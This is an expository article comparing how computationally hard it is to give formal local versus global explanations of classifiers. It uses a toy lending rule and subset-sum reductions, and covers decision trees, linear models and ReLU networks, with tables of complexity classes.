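# Explaining One Output or All Outputs of a Neural Network: Which Is Computationally Harder

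## Local and global questions about a network, and how their difficulty is measured

A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of feature values and returns a class. Interpretability researchers, who try to make such functions understandable to people, distinguish local explanations from global ones. A local explanation accounts for the output on one given input, such as a lending model's refusal of a particular applicant. A global explanation must hold for every input, or across a stated distribution of inputs. A local explanation is not always easier to compute than a global one, even though it concerns only one input.

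Researchers can check that assumption with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. The theory needs exact definitions, so the results cover explanations that are sets of input features with a mathematical guarantee, not heat maps or plausible prose. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) set up the approach for questions about single inputs, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) added the global counterparts and compared the two. Either the local or the global version can be harder, depending on the question and the kind of model.

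### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A small function is enough to show all the definitions at work. It takes four features, x1 to x4, each either 0 or 1, and returns

f = (x1 OR x2) AND x3.

It can be read as a toy lending rule. The applicant needs a salary (x1) or a guarantor (x2), and in either case a clean credit record (x3). Feature x4 records whether the application came by post and has no effect.

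Take the applicant (1,1,1,1), for whom the output is 1, a loan. A sufficient reason is a set of features that, once fixed at the values they have in this input, keeps the output the same whatever the other features do. The set {1,3} qualifies: given a salary and a clean record, the guarantor and the envelope make no difference. So does {2,3}. Larger sets that contain one of these also qualify, but they carry dead weight. In symbols, a set S is a local sufficient reason for f at the input x if

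∀z: f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x).

Here z ranges over all possible inputs, and the expression in brackets is the input that takes the values of the features in S from x and the rest from z.

The global version puts one more quantifier in front. S is a global sufficient reason for f if

∀x ∀z: f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x).

For a global sufficient reason, the same set of features must work from every starting input, although the values at which they are fixed differ from one input to the next. This rules out {1,3}. If the starting input is (0,1,1,1), an applicant with a guarantor but no salary, then removing the guarantor while holding features 1 and 3 fixed changes the approval to a refusal. The set {2,3} fails in the same way for an applicant with a salary but no guarantor, and {1,2} fails because a bad credit record turns any approval into a refusal. This leaves {1,2,3} as the only global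 sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed.

This global reason is the list of features that ever matter. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) criticize the strict definition because in a realistic model the list may include nearly every feature, in which case it explains little.

Small explanations are more useful than large ones, but "small" has two meanings, which differ in computational difficulty. An explanation is subset-minimal if dropping any feature would make it invalid. It is minimum-size if no valid explanation has fewer features. For the applicant (1,1,1,1), the subset-minimal explanations {1,3} and {2,3} are also minimum-size, because no single feature suffices. The two meanings differ for the applicant (0,0,0,0), who is refused. The bad record alone guarantees the refusal, so {3} is a minimum-size sufficient reason. The set {1,2} also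 guarantees it, because an applicant with neither salary nor guarantor is refused whatever the record. Neither feature can be dropped, so {1,2} is subset-minimal, but it is twice as large as {3}.

A greedy procedure finds a subset-minimal reason. It starts with all the features, tries to drop each one in turn, and permanently removes a feature if the remaining set is still sufficient. With n features this takes n checks. For (0,0,0,0) the procedure ends at {3} if it tries to drop feature 1 or 2 first, and at {1,2} if it tries feature 3 first. The checks don't show that the second order leads to a larger reason, so the greedy procedure can't guarantee one of minimum size.

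Contrastive reasons approach the same output from the other side. A set S is a local contrastive reason at x if changing the features in S can alter the output:

∃z: f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x).

For (1,1,1,1), the subset-minimal contrastive reasons are {3} and {1,2}, because the output changes if the applicant loses either the good credit record or both the salary and the guarantor. A set S is sufficient exactly when the features outside S do not form a contrastive reason. A set is a global contrastive reason if, for every input, changing the features in the set can alter the output (∀x ∃z). In the lending rule, {1,3} is a global contrastive reason because setting the salary and credit record can produce either verdict for any applicant. The set {3} is not, because changing the credit record has no effect for an applicant with neither salary nor guarantor.

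### Five questions in two forms

Bassan and colleagues based their 2024 comparison on five questions, each with a local and a global form. The answers for the lending rule are short enough to fit in a table.

| Question | Local form, at (1,1,1,1) | Global form |
|---|---|---|
| Is the set S a sufficient reason? | {1,3}: yes | {1,3}: no; {1,2,3}: yes |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | Yes from k = 2 upwards | Yes from k = 3 upwards |
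| Is feature i necessary? | Only feature 3 | No feature |
| Is feature i redundant? | Only feature 4 | Only feature 4 |
| With S = {3} fixed, what share of completions keeps the output? | 6 of 8 | 104 of 128 |

Complexity theory usually works with yes-or-no questions, so the minimum-size question here is whether a reason of size at most k exists. Finding the smallest reason is at least as hard as answering this question, so a hardness result for one applies to the other.

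A feature is locally necessary if every sufficient reason for the input contains it. With binary features this comes down to something very simple, namely that flipping the feature by itself changes the output. A globally necessary feature has to do so at every input, and the lending rule has none. (In a parity function, which returns 1 when an odd number of features are 1, every feature is globally necessary.)

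A locally redundant feature, the opposite extreme from a necessary one, belongs to no subset-minimal sufficient reason for the input. Features 1 and 2 are neither necessary nor redundant at (1,1,1,1), because either can replace the other. At (1,0,1,1), where there is a salary but no guarantor, {1,3} is the only subset-minimal reason left, so feature 2 is redundant for that applicant. It is not globally redundant, because the output for some other applicants depends on it. A feature that is not globally redundant is called relevant, meaning that changing it alters the output for at least one input.

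The last question concerns a proportion rather than a guarantee. Some features are fixed, the others take every combination of values, and we count the combinations (the completions) that preserve the output. If only the clean record of (1,1,1,1) is fixed, there are eight completions, and the loan is still approved in six of them. That proportion is also the probability of keeping the output when the free features are independent fair coin flips. The global version counts the pairs of a starting input and a completion in which the output is preserved. Eight of the sixteen inputs have a bad record, and all 8 completions preserve their refusal. Six inputs are approvals, which 6 of 8 completions preserve. The other two are refusals with a clean record, which only 2 of 8 preserve. The total is 64 + 36 + 4 = 104 out of 128 pairs, or about 81%. Barceló and colleagues had used a slightly different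 local count, the number of completions with output 1. The two counts are equal if the original output is 1, and otherwise they add up to the total number of completions.

*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) uses "global" in a different sense, tying a global explanation to one output class. A global necessary reason for class 1 is a condition that every input with output 1 satisfies. In the lending rule, "x3 = 1" is such a condition, since nobody gets a loan without a clean record. Feature 3 is still not globally necessary in the table's sense, because flipping it does not change the decision for some applicants.

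Another alternative is the "absolute" sufficient reason, a partial list of values, such as x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, that forces one particular class. A global sufficient reason lists only features, not their values. The 2024 definitions are better for comparing difficulty than these alternatives because the local and global forms use the same condition and differ only in the range of inputs.

### Complexity classes, read off the quantifiers

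A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the instance's size. Here the instance includes the whole model, with all its weights. Running a network on one input is in P, since it takes one matrix multiplication per layer. But n binary features have 2ⁿ combinations, so running the network on all of them becomes infeasible well before n reaches 100.

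Deciding whether a feature is locally necessary is in P because it takes only two runs of the network, one before flipping the feature and one after, with no quantifier over inputs. This result depends on the features being discrete. Bassan and colleagues note that with continuous inputs the question becomes NP-complete, since a feature then has infinitely many possible values.

Checking a contrastive reason involves a quantifier, since it means deciding whether there is a z that changes the output. Finding such a z may take a long search, but a single run of the network confirms it. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs of this kind. Checking a sufficient reason means deciding whether the output stays the same for all z. Here a no answer has a short proof, namely one completion that changes the output, and problems of this type make up coNP. A yes answer has no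 obvious short proof, because it is a claim about every completion.

The minimum-size question is whether there is a set S of at most k features such that, for all z, the output stays the same. Even given a candidate S, checking that it works is a coNP problem. Questions of the form "there is a choice such that for all cases ..." make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

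Local redundancy has the reverse form, Π₂ᵖ. Feature i is redundant if, for every sufficient set S, the set S \ {i} is also sufficient. To refute this, one must exhibit a set S and a completion that breaks S \ {i}, then show that no completion breaks S itself. The refutation has the form "there is ... for all ...", so the original statement has the form "for all ... there is ...".

Counting completions belongs to #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. The standard example is counting the true/false assignments that make a logical formula true.

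The quantifiers in a question give only an upper bound on its difficulty, because hidden structure may make the question easier. The global minimum-size question (∃S ∀x ∀z), for example, has the same form as the local one, but the two may still differ in difficulty. Proving that a problem is complete for a class gives a matching lower bound. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. The second condition alone is called hardness. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

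Checking sufficient reasons in a neural network is coNP-complete. Barceló and colleagues prove that a network can imitate any logical circuit, gate by gate. The unit max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT, and max(0, x1 + ... + xm − (m − 1)) computes the AND of m inputs. Any logical formula can therefore be turned into a network and run on an arbitrary input. If the output is 0, the formula is not always true. If the output is 1, the formula is always true exactly when the empty set is a sufficient reason, meaning that the output stays 1 with no inputs fixed. Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is true under every assignment is coNP-complete, so checking sufficient reasons is at least as hard.

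The global check is also coNP-complete for networks. It adds "for all x" to the local check's "for all z", so a single pair of inputs is still enough to refute the claim.

Claims that one question is harder than another depend on unproved assumptions. Nobody has shown that P differs from NP, or that the second level of the hierarchy is harder than NP and coNP, although most theorists expect both. Comparisons with #P need extra care, as Barceló and colleagues point out, because #P consists of counting problems and the other classes consist of yes-or-no problems. Using a related decision class in place of #P solves this.

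### Three kinds of model

Both the 2020 and the 2024 paper treat three model classes that people commonly place at opposite ends of the interpretability scale.

The neural networks are multilayer perceptrons. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant called the bias. Hidden units then apply the ReLU function, max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero. The final unit instead returns 1 if its sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The weights are rational numbers, and their digits count towards the size of the network.

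A linear threshold model, or perceptron, is a neural network without hidden layers. It adds up the weighted features and compares the total with a threshold.

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the branch for 0 or 1 until it reaches a leaf with a class label. Free binary decision diagrams generalize trees by letting branches merge, so several paths can share later tests. "Free" means no path tests the same feature twice.

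The lending rule can be written as a perceptron, a decision tree or a neural network. The perceptron returns 1 when x1 + x2 + 2·x3 is at least 3. The decision tree tests x3 first, then x1, then x2 if needed. The network has two hidden units. One computes h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), which is 1 only when salary and guarantor are both missing, and the other passes x3 along. The output is 1 when x3 − h is at least 1. All three models have the same explanations, because sufficient reasons depend only on the function. Model classes differ in how much work it takes to extract an explanation from the description, and in which functions a description of reasonable size can express; no perceptron, for example, can compute parity.

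### What "easier" means

Barceló and colleagues asked whether the folklore claim that linear models and trees are more interpretable than deep networks has a counterpart in complexity theory. They call one class of models strictly more "c-interpretable" (c for computational) than another on a given question if the question is in some complexity class for the first and hard for a strictly larger complexity class for the second.

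The question of how few features must change to flip the output illustrates the definition. That number is the size of a minimum-size contrastive reason. For a perceptron, one ranks the features by how far flipping each one moves the sum towards the other side of the threshold, then flips them in that order until the output changes. For (1,1,1,1) in the lending rule, flipping feature 3, which has the largest effect, is enough. In a decision diagram, one works upwards from the leaves and records at each node the fewest flips needed to reach a leaf with the opposite label. Both methods run in polynomial time. For multilayer networks the question is NP-complete, so the folklore holds for this question. However, the 2020 results gave no overall ranking between perceptrons and decision diagrams, since each was easier for at least one question.

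Global questions were left for later work, though the framework was said to extend to them easily. In 2024, Bassan and colleagues supplied a definition that keeps the model class fixed and compares the local and global forms of one question. A model class is strictly more locally interpretable for a question if the local form lies in some complexity class and the global form is hard for a strictly larger one. It is strictly more globally interpretable if the reverse holds. In some cases, both forms are complete for the same complexity class, and neither label applies.

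Each complexity result applies to a particular question about a particular class of models. It also describes only the worst case, a limitation that Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. Given the usual beliefs about P and NP, a hardness result means that no algorithm is fast on every network in the class. The networks used to prove hardness are constructed from logical formulas or graph problems rather than trained on data. The theorems don't establish whether a particular trained network is far easier to explain than the worst case.

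The classes described above also don't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness proofs of 2020 already hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer theory, parameterized complexity, which treats the number of permitted changes as a separate small quantity. Under that theory's own unproved assumptions, and with a limit on the number of digits in the weights, they showed that networks with 6 layers are strictly more interpretable than networks with 36 on the question of the smallest change.

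## When explaining all inputs is harder

A local question concerns one input whose feature values are already known. A global question covers every possible input, so what was a single calculation can become a search for an input on which the explanation fails. The global question is not always harder, but Bassan and colleagues found two cases in which it is strictly harder, under the usual assumptions about complexity classes: sufficient reasons in linear threshold models and necessary features in multilayer networks.

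### A linear model at one input

Take a model with four binary features and the rule

f = 1 if 3a + 5b + 8c + y ≥ 13, and f = 0 otherwise.

At the input (1,1,1,1) the sum is 17, which is 4 more than the threshold. If some features are fixed and the others can vary, the worst case is that every free feature drops to 0. Each drop lowers the sum by that feature's weight, regardless of the other features, so the fixed set is sufficient exactly when the weights of the free features add up to 4 or less. For example, {b,c} is sufficient because the weights of a and y add up to 4, but {a,c} is insufficient because the weights of b and y add up to 6.

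In a linear model, freeing the features from lightest to heaviest always gives a sufficient reason of minimum size. Here the order is y (1), a (3), b (5) and c (8). Freeing y and a uses up the slack of 4, and freeing b as well would bring the total to 9, so {b,c} remains. No smaller set is sufficient, because any three free features weigh at least 9. The greedy procedure described earlier could end with a larger reason than necessary because it tried the features in an arbitrary order.

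For an input that the model rejects, the worst case is the highest sum. The input (0,0,1,0), for example, has a sum of 8. Feature c is already at 1 and cannot raise the sum, while y can add 1, a can add 3 and b can add 5. The sum has to stay below 13, so the free features can add at most 4. Features c, y and a can therefore all be free, and the set {b} is sufficient because the sum cannot exceed 12 while b stays at 0.

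Negative weights need one adjustment, because a free feature with a negative weight lowers the sum when it is 1. For an input x with output 1, weights wᵢ and threshold t, the set S is sufficient exactly when

Σ(i in S) wᵢxᵢ + Σ(i not in S) min(0, wᵢ) ≥ t.

This takes one addition per feature, so the local check and the local minimum-size question are both in P for linear models, as Barceló and colleagues proved.

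The method works because a strict guarantee depends only on the worst completion. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) considers a weaker guarantee, where the output has to stay the same in only a stated share of the completions. Even for a linear model, the size of the smallest such reason can't be found in polynomial time unless every counting problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time.

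### The same model at every input

The set {a,b,c} is a global sufficient reason for the same rule if y never changes the verdict. Since y adds only 1, it can change the verdict only if the other three features add up to exactly 12. Their eight settings give the sums 0, 3, 5, 8, 8, 11, 13 and 16. None is 12, so {a,b,c} is a global sufficient reason.

If the threshold rises from 13 to 14, y affects the output when the other inputs add up to 13. This happens when a is 0 and b and c are 1, so {a,b,c} is no longer sufficient at every input. It is still sufficient at 14 of the 16 inputs, and a check that covered only those would miss the failure.

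At threshold 13, the model computes b AND c, so feature a never affects the output despite its weight of 3. Raising the threshold to 14 with the same weights makes the model compute b AND c AND (a OR y). All four features are then relevant, so the smallest global sufficient reason grows from two features to four.

Checking whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 add up to a target is a small instance of subset-sum, a standard NP-complete problem. Any other instance can be encoded in a linear model the same way. Given positive whole numbers z₁ to zₙ and a target T, the model has n features with those numbers as weights, one more feature y with weight 1, and a threshold of T + 1. The first n features form a global sufficient reason exactly when no selection of the numbers adds up to T. A fast global check would therefore also give a fast way to solve subset-sum. The global check is coNP-complete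 because the features are sufficient when no such selection exists, rather than when one does. Bassan and colleagues give the extra feature a weight of 1/2 and set the threshold at T + 1/4, which has the same effect.

When all weights are positive, the free features can raise the sum by at most their total weight, U. They can change the output only if the fixed features add up to less than the threshold t but at least t − U. At a single input, the fixed features have one known sum, so only that sum has to be checked. Over all inputs, they have up to 2ⁿ different sums, and the set is sufficient only if none of them is in this range. The local method breaks down here because setting each feature to its extreme gives only the lowest and highest sums, 0 and 16 in the example, and doesn't show whether some sum in between is 13.

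The global minimum-size question also involves choosing a set, but it does not require a search through candidate sets, because the smallest global sufficient reason consists of exactly the relevant features. To refute the claim that k features are enough, one lists k + 1 relevant features, each with two inputs that differ only in that feature and receive different outputs. This list is short and quick to verify, so the question is in coNP.

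The same construction proves that the minimum-size question is coNP-hard. Suppose some selection of the numbers adds up to T. Then y is relevant, and so is every other feature:

- If a feature belongs to the selection, switch on the selection and y. The sum is T + 1 and the output is 1. Switching the feature off lowers the sum to T or less.
- If a feature lies outside the selection, switch on the selection alone. The sum is T and the output is 0. Switching the feature on raises the sum to at least T + 1.

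If some selection adds up to T, all n + 1 features are needed. Otherwise, y is irrelevant and n features are enough. Deciding whether n features are enough therefore solves the subset-sum problem.

Bassan and colleagues read these results as support for a remark in Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) that a linear classifier's weights can help to interpret its individual decisions, but perhaps not its overall behaviour. In the toy model, for example, the weight of *a* gives its exact contribution to any one sum but doesn't show whether *a* ever changes a decision.

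Adding hidden layers raises the local check from P to coNP-complete but leaves the global check in the same class.

### When the linear case becomes easy again

Subset-sum is hard only if the numbers are large. For small whole numbers, the standard technique of dynamic programming avoids going through all the selections by building the list of attainable sums one feature at a time. With no features, the list contains only 0. Adding the weight 3 gives 0 and 3, adding 5 gives 0, 3, 5 and 8, and adding 8 gives 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13 and 16. The final step is to check whether any of these sums lies inside the window. Repeating the procedure with each feature in turn as the only free one finds all the relevant features, and with them the smallest global sufficient reason.

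The list stays short because different selections often have the same sum. If a model has 100 features and its weights are whole numbers between −127 and 127, at most 12,701 different sums are possible. Building the list takes roughly 1.3 million steps, whereas the features have more than 10³⁰ combinations of values. But if each weight has 60 binary digits, the list could grow to about 10²⁰ entries.

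This is consistent with the coNP-completeness result because a model's size depends on the number of digits in its weights, not on their values, and a number with d binary digits can be almost as large as 2ᵈ. Time proportional to the weights' values can therefore be exponential in the model's size. For linear models with coarse weights, the global questions are easy in practice as well as in theory. Rounding a trained model's weights would make them coarse, but the guarantee would then cover only the rounded model.

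The hardness also depends on the features taking discrete values. If a, b and c can instead take any value between 0 and 1, their weighted sum can take any value between 0 and 16, and comparing this interval with the window is enough to decide the global check. At threshold 13, for example, y now matters, because b = 1, c = 7/8 and a = 0 give a sum of exactly 12. Bassan and colleagues state in their paper's appendix that the hardness proofs for linear models carry over to continuous inputs, but this appears to be wrong for the global check when features range over an interval.

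Multilayer networks remain hard to explain even with small weights or continuous inputs. The networks that imitate logical formulas use only weights of 1 and −1 and small biases. For continuous inputs, Bassan and colleagues cite earlier work on verifying ReLU networks, which implies that checking a sufficient reason remains coNP-complete.

### Necessary features in a multilayer network

With binary features, checking local necessity takes two runs of the network, one on the original input and one with the feature flipped. A feature is globally necessary if flipping it changes the output for all 2ⁿ inputs. A single input where the output stays the same is enough to disprove this, so checking global necessity is in coNP.

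Bassan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a feature is globally necessary is also coNP-hard, by a reduction from recognizing tautologies, which are formulas that are true under every assignment. The reduction takes any logical formula ψ, adds a new variable y, and converts ψ AND y into a network. If ψ is a tautology, the output equals y, so flipping y changes the output at every input. If ψ is false under some assignment, the output there is 0 whatever the value of y, so flipping y has no effect there. Feature y is therefore globally necessary exactly when ψ is a tautology.

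The toy lending rule has this form, with x1 OR x2 as ψ and the credit record as y. ψ is false only for applicants with neither a salary nor a guarantor. A formula with hundreds of variables may be false under only one assignment, and no known method always finds that assignment quickly.

For linear models, checking global necessity remains easy, even though it also covers every input. Flipping a feature changes the model's output when the sum of the other features falls inside a window as wide as the feature's weight. Global necessity requires every attainable sum to fall inside this window. If the lowest and highest sums are both inside, so are all the sums between them, so checking those two is enough. Sufficiency requires every sum to stay outside the relevant window, and checking the two extremes is not enough because a sum between them can still fall inside.

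Very few linear models pass the test. If every sum falls inside the window, the model just copies or negates the feature. The test that Bassan and colleagues published for linear models is wrong in exactly this case. For f = x1, it classifies x1 as not globally necessary. Checking the two extreme sums as described above corrects the error, and their conclusion that the question is in P still holds.

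For a decision tree, an algorithm can compare the leaves in pairs. Each leaf corresponds to one path, and so to one list of tested values. Feature i fails to be globally necessary in two situations:

- Some path never tests i, so flipping i changes nothing for the inputs that follow this path.
- Two leaves have the same label, and their paths disagree about i and about no other feature. Some input then moves from one leaf to the other when i flips, and the output stays the same.

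If neither situation occurs, every flip changes the output. The published algorithm checks only for the second situation, but it needs to check for the first as well. A tree with m leaves has m(m − 1)/2 pairs of leaves, so comparing them all takes polynomial time. The tautology argument does not apply to trees, because writing a formula as a tree can require exponentially many leaves. Bassan and colleagues claim the same result for free decision diagrams, in which branches can merge. But exponentially many paths may lead to one leaf in these diagrams, so the algorithm as they describe it is fast only for trees.

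### Conditions that a whole class must meet

Few features change the output on every input when flipped, so this kind of global necessity is seldom informative about a model. The class-specific notion of Calautti and colleagues applies more widely. It is a condition that every input in a class satisfies, so any input that violates it is assigned a different class. They point out that such a condition can also expose bias, as when a model grants loans only to men.

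Calautti and colleagues define a condition as a list of requirements joined by AND. Each requirement either gives a feature a value, as in x3 = 1, or compares two features, as in x1 = x2 or x1 ≠ x2. They leave out OR because it would allow a condition to list every input in the class one by one, which would be exact but unreadable.

A class can have many necessary conditions, including the empty one, which every input satisfies. The most informative is the one that the fewest inputs satisfy. For approvals under the lending rule, this is x3 = 1, which eight inputs satisfy, six of them approvals. For refusals, only the empty condition is necessary, because an applicant can be refused either for a bad record or for lacking both a salary and a guarantor, and no single requirement holds in both cases.

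Checking such a condition is easy for a linear model, even though it concerns every input. In the model with threshold 14, for example, b = 1 is necessary for the output 1, because setting b to 0 and every other feature to 1 gives a sum of only 12. Only one side of the threshold matters here, and a single extreme sum is enough. Testing a comparison between features, such as a = y, takes one extra step. The test looks for an accepted input with a ≠ y, so y can be replaced by 1 − a. This leaves a linear model with one fewer feature, on which the same method works.

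Calautti and colleagues show that for linear models and decision trees, this check needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input size. For decision diagrams it is complete for NL, the class of problems solvable with equally little memory by an algorithm that can also guess. The check is therefore in P for all three kinds of model. For multilayer networks it is coNP-complete. The proof builds a formula into the network and uses an impossible condition, 1 = 0, which is necessary for class 1 exactly when the network never outputs 1, meaning that the formula is never true. But for one given input, running the network once is enough to tell whether the condition is violated.

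Asking for the most informative condition makes the problem harder only for networks. Any necessary condition that can be strengthened can be strengthened by adding a single requirement, and with n features there are only about n² requirements to try. Checking that the condition covers the whole class is a coNP problem, while checking that no requirement is missing is an NP problem, because each candidate can be ruled out by an input in the class that violates it. A problem that combines an NP check and a coNP check belongs to the class Dᴾ, and for networks this one is Dᴾ-complete.

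The same property gives a way to compute the most informative condition. The method starts with the empty condition and keeps adding new requirements that leave it necessary, until no more can be added. The number of checks is polynomial in n, and each check is fast for linear models and decision diagrams. For networks, Calautti and colleagues propose using a SAT solver, a program that searches for assignments satisfying a logical formula, for each check. They leave developing and testing such algorithms to future work, so it is not yet known how large a network the method could handle.

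## When explaining a single input is harder

In multilayer networks and decision trees, finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder for one input than for all inputs together. Bassan and colleagues proved this under the usual assumptions about complexity classes, and they found the same pattern for identifying redundant features. One input is harder to explain because it can have exponentially many subset-minimal sufficient reasons, while the whole function has only one that holds for all inputs.

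### Only one minimal reason covers all inputs

A feature is relevant if changing it alone changes the output for at least one input. Every global sufficient reason must contain all the relevant features. If it left one out, there would be two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different outputs. They would agree on every feature in the set, so the set would not determine the output.

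The relevant features are also enough to form a global sufficient reason. Suppose that a set S is not a global sufficient reason, so two inputs agree on S but receive different outputs. If we change the features in which they differ, one at a time, until the first input matches the second, the output must change at some step. The feature changed at that step is relevant, and S does not contain it because the two inputs agree on S.

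In the lending rule, (x1 OR x2) AND x3, the applicants (0,1,1,1) and (0,0,1,0) agree on features 1 and 3, but only the first gets the loan. Changing the first applicant's feature 4 gives (0,1,1,0), which is still approved. Then changing feature 2 gives (0,0,1,0), which is refused. Feature 2 is therefore relevant, and {1,3} fails because it lacks that feature.

The global sufficient reasons are thus exactly the sets that contain all the relevant features. The set of relevant features is the only subset-minimal global sufficient reason and the only one of minimum size, so the two meanings of "small" coincide. The proof uses inputs that combine values from two other inputs, so it fails if some combinations of values don't count as inputs.

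Bassan and colleagues prove uniqueness differently, by showing that the features shared by two global sufficient reasons I and J are themselves a global sufficient reason. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, gives a short version of this argument that works for features with any finite number of values. Suppose two inputs x and z agree on the shared features, and let t be a third input with the features in I from x and all others from z. Since t agrees with x on I, it has the same output as x. It also agrees with z on J, so it has the same output as z. Therefore x and z have the same output.

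This argument fails locally because it uses the guarantee for J at z, while a local reason guarantees the output only at x. For the applicant (1,1,1,1), {1,3} and {2,3} are each sufficient, but feature 3, which they share, is not.

To show how many minimal reasons one input can have, Bassan and colleagues use a function that returns 1 when at least half of its n features are 1 (rounding down if n is odd). When all features are 1, fixing any half of them guarantees the output, and fixing fewer does not. The number of these minimal reasons grows like 2ⁿ/√n, from 6 for n = 4 to 184,756 for n = 20 and about 10²⁹ for n = 100. The function has only one global sufficient reason, the full set of features, because every feature is relevant.

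The local question becomes hard when minimal reasons differ in size and no quick rule finds the smallest. Having many candidates does not by itself make it hard. This function is a linear threshold model, and all its minimal reasons at that input have the same size, so any of them is a smallest reason.

### Deleting features one at a time

When the greedy procedure looks for a local reason, the order in which it tries to drop features can greatly affect the size of the result. Take the rule (x1 OR ... OR xm) AND y at the input where every feature is 0. If the procedure tries y first, it can drop it because the other features are still fixed at 0, but it then has to keep all m of them. If it tries any other feature first, it ends with {y}. For m = 100, a bad order gives an explanation 100 times as large as necessary.

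In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) measured a milder effect on a network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Explanations averaged 153 of the 784 pixels when the procedure went through the pixels in order of the output's sensitivity to them, and 231 when it went through them in image order.

The global procedure gives the same result whatever order it tests the features in, because dropping a feature fails exactly when the feature is relevant, regardless of what the procedure has already dropped. In the lending rule, it keeps features 1, 2 and 3 and drops 4, whether it goes from 1 to 4 or from 4 to 1. Since no test depends on the result of an earlier one, a computer can also test all the features in parallel.

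### The smallest reason in a network

Barceló and colleagues proved that the minimum-size question for a single input of a network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The question has the "there is a set such that for all completions" form of that class. A small construction shows why choosing the set can be so hard.

It starts from a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. Given a formula ψ with two groups of variables, a₁ to aₘ and b, is there a setting of the a-variables that makes ψ true whatever the b-variables are? For each variable aᵢ, the construction introduces two features, uᵢ and vᵢ, and it keeps the b-variables as features. The function returns 1 if both of these conditions hold:

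- Every pair uᵢ, vᵢ contains at least one 1.
- Either some pair contains two 1s, or ψ is true with the u-features in place of the a-variables.

At the input where every feature is 1, the output is 1. A sufficient reason for this output must include at least one feature from each pair, because otherwise both features in a pair could change to 0. A reason with only m features therefore includes exactly one from each pair and none of the b-features. Including uᵢ stands for setting aᵢ to true, and including vᵢ for setting it to false.

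Suppose the other feature in every pair is 0. Then no pair contains two 1s and the output depends only on ψ, so ψ must be true for every setting of b. If any of those other features is 1, its pair contains two 1s and the output is 1. A sufficient reason with m features therefore exists exactly when some setting of the a-variables makes ψ true for every setting of b. There are 2ᵐ candidate sets, and testing even one of them is a coNP problem.

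For all inputs together, there is no set to choose. The question is only whether the network has at most k relevant features. This is in coNP because, as with linear models, k + 1 relevant features refute the claim that k are enough. It is also coNP-hard, even for k = 0, when the question is whether the output is constant. If a network computes ψ AND y, with y a new variable, its output is constant exactly when ψ is never true, and deciding that is coNP-complete.

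Both versions are intractable in the worst case. The global version is a single coNP problem, while the local version requires searching among candidate sets and solving a coNP problem to test each one.

### The smallest reason in a decision tree

In a decision tree, it is easy to test whether a candidate set of features is sufficient, both for one input and for all inputs. For one input, the test only has to check the leaves with the opposite label. The set is sufficient if every path to such a leaf requires at least one feature in the set to have a different value than it has in the input.

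The lending tree tests x3, then x1, then x2 if needed. It classifies the applicant (0,0,0,0) as a refusal. Two paths lead to approval. The first requires x3 = 1 and x1 = 1, and the second requires x3 = 1, x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. The applicant differs from the first path in features 1 and 3, and from the second in features 2 and 3. A sufficient reason for the refusal must therefore contain at least one feature from {1,3} and at least one from {2,3}. The subset-minimal choices are {3} and {1,2}.

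A hitting set for a list of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. Finding a smallest hitting set is a standard NP-complete problem, and Barceló and colleagues proved that finding a smallest local reason in a tree is NP-complete too.

The global version can be solved in polynomial time. A feature is relevant exactly when two leaves with different labels have paths that disagree on that feature and no other. The lending tree has two leaves for approval and two for refusal, so there are four pairs to compare. Comparing them shows that features 1, 2 and 3 are relevant. Feature 4 appears on no path, so it is irrelevant. A tree with m leaves has at most m²/4 pairs of leaves with different labels.

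### Redundant features

A feature is globally redundant exactly when it is not relevant. In a tree, this can be checked in polynomial time by comparing leaves. In a network, a single pair of inputs is enough to disprove redundancy, so the question is in coNP. It is also coNP-complete, because in the formula ψ AND y, the feature y is redundant exactly when ψ is never true. Simas reports the same complexity class for logical circuits.

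A feature is not locally redundant if some set of features is sufficient with it but insufficient without it. For a decision tree, both properties can be checked quickly for a given set, and deciding whether a feature is locally redundant is coNP-complete. For a neural network, checking that a given set is sufficient is itself a coNP problem, and deciding local redundancy is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

For neural networks, deciding whether a feature is redundant is harder for one input than for all inputs, but the reverse is true of deciding whether a feature is necessary.

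In linear models, the two forms of redundancy are equally hard to check. The earlier model has the sum 3a + 5b + 8c + y and threshold 14. At the input (1,1,1,1), fixing b, c and y guarantees a sum of at least 14, but fixing only b and c guarantees only 13, so y is not redundant. If the threshold were 13, y would be redundant at this input because no selection from 3, 5 and 8 adds up to 12. Looking for such a selection is the same subset-sum problem that made the global check hard, because choosing which features to fix at 1 produces the same sums as choosing a starting input.

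### Results for all five questions

The table gives the classes that Bassan and colleagues report, with "-c" for "complete". Many of the local results come from earlier work.

| Question | Tree, local | Tree, global | Linear, local | Linear, global | Network, local | Network, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is S a sufficient reason? | P | P | P | coNP-c | coNP-c | coNP-c |
| Is there one with at most k features? | NP-c | P | P | coNP-c | Σ₂ᵖ-c | coNP-c |
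| Is feature i redundant? | coNP-c | P | coNP-c | coNP-c | Π₂ᵖ-c | coNP-c |
| Is feature i necessary? | P | P | P | P | P | coNP-c |
| What share of completions keeps the output? | P | P | #P-c | #P-c | #P-c | #P-c |

Bassan and colleagues state the tree results for free decision diagrams in general. As with necessity, their global algorithms are fast only for trees.

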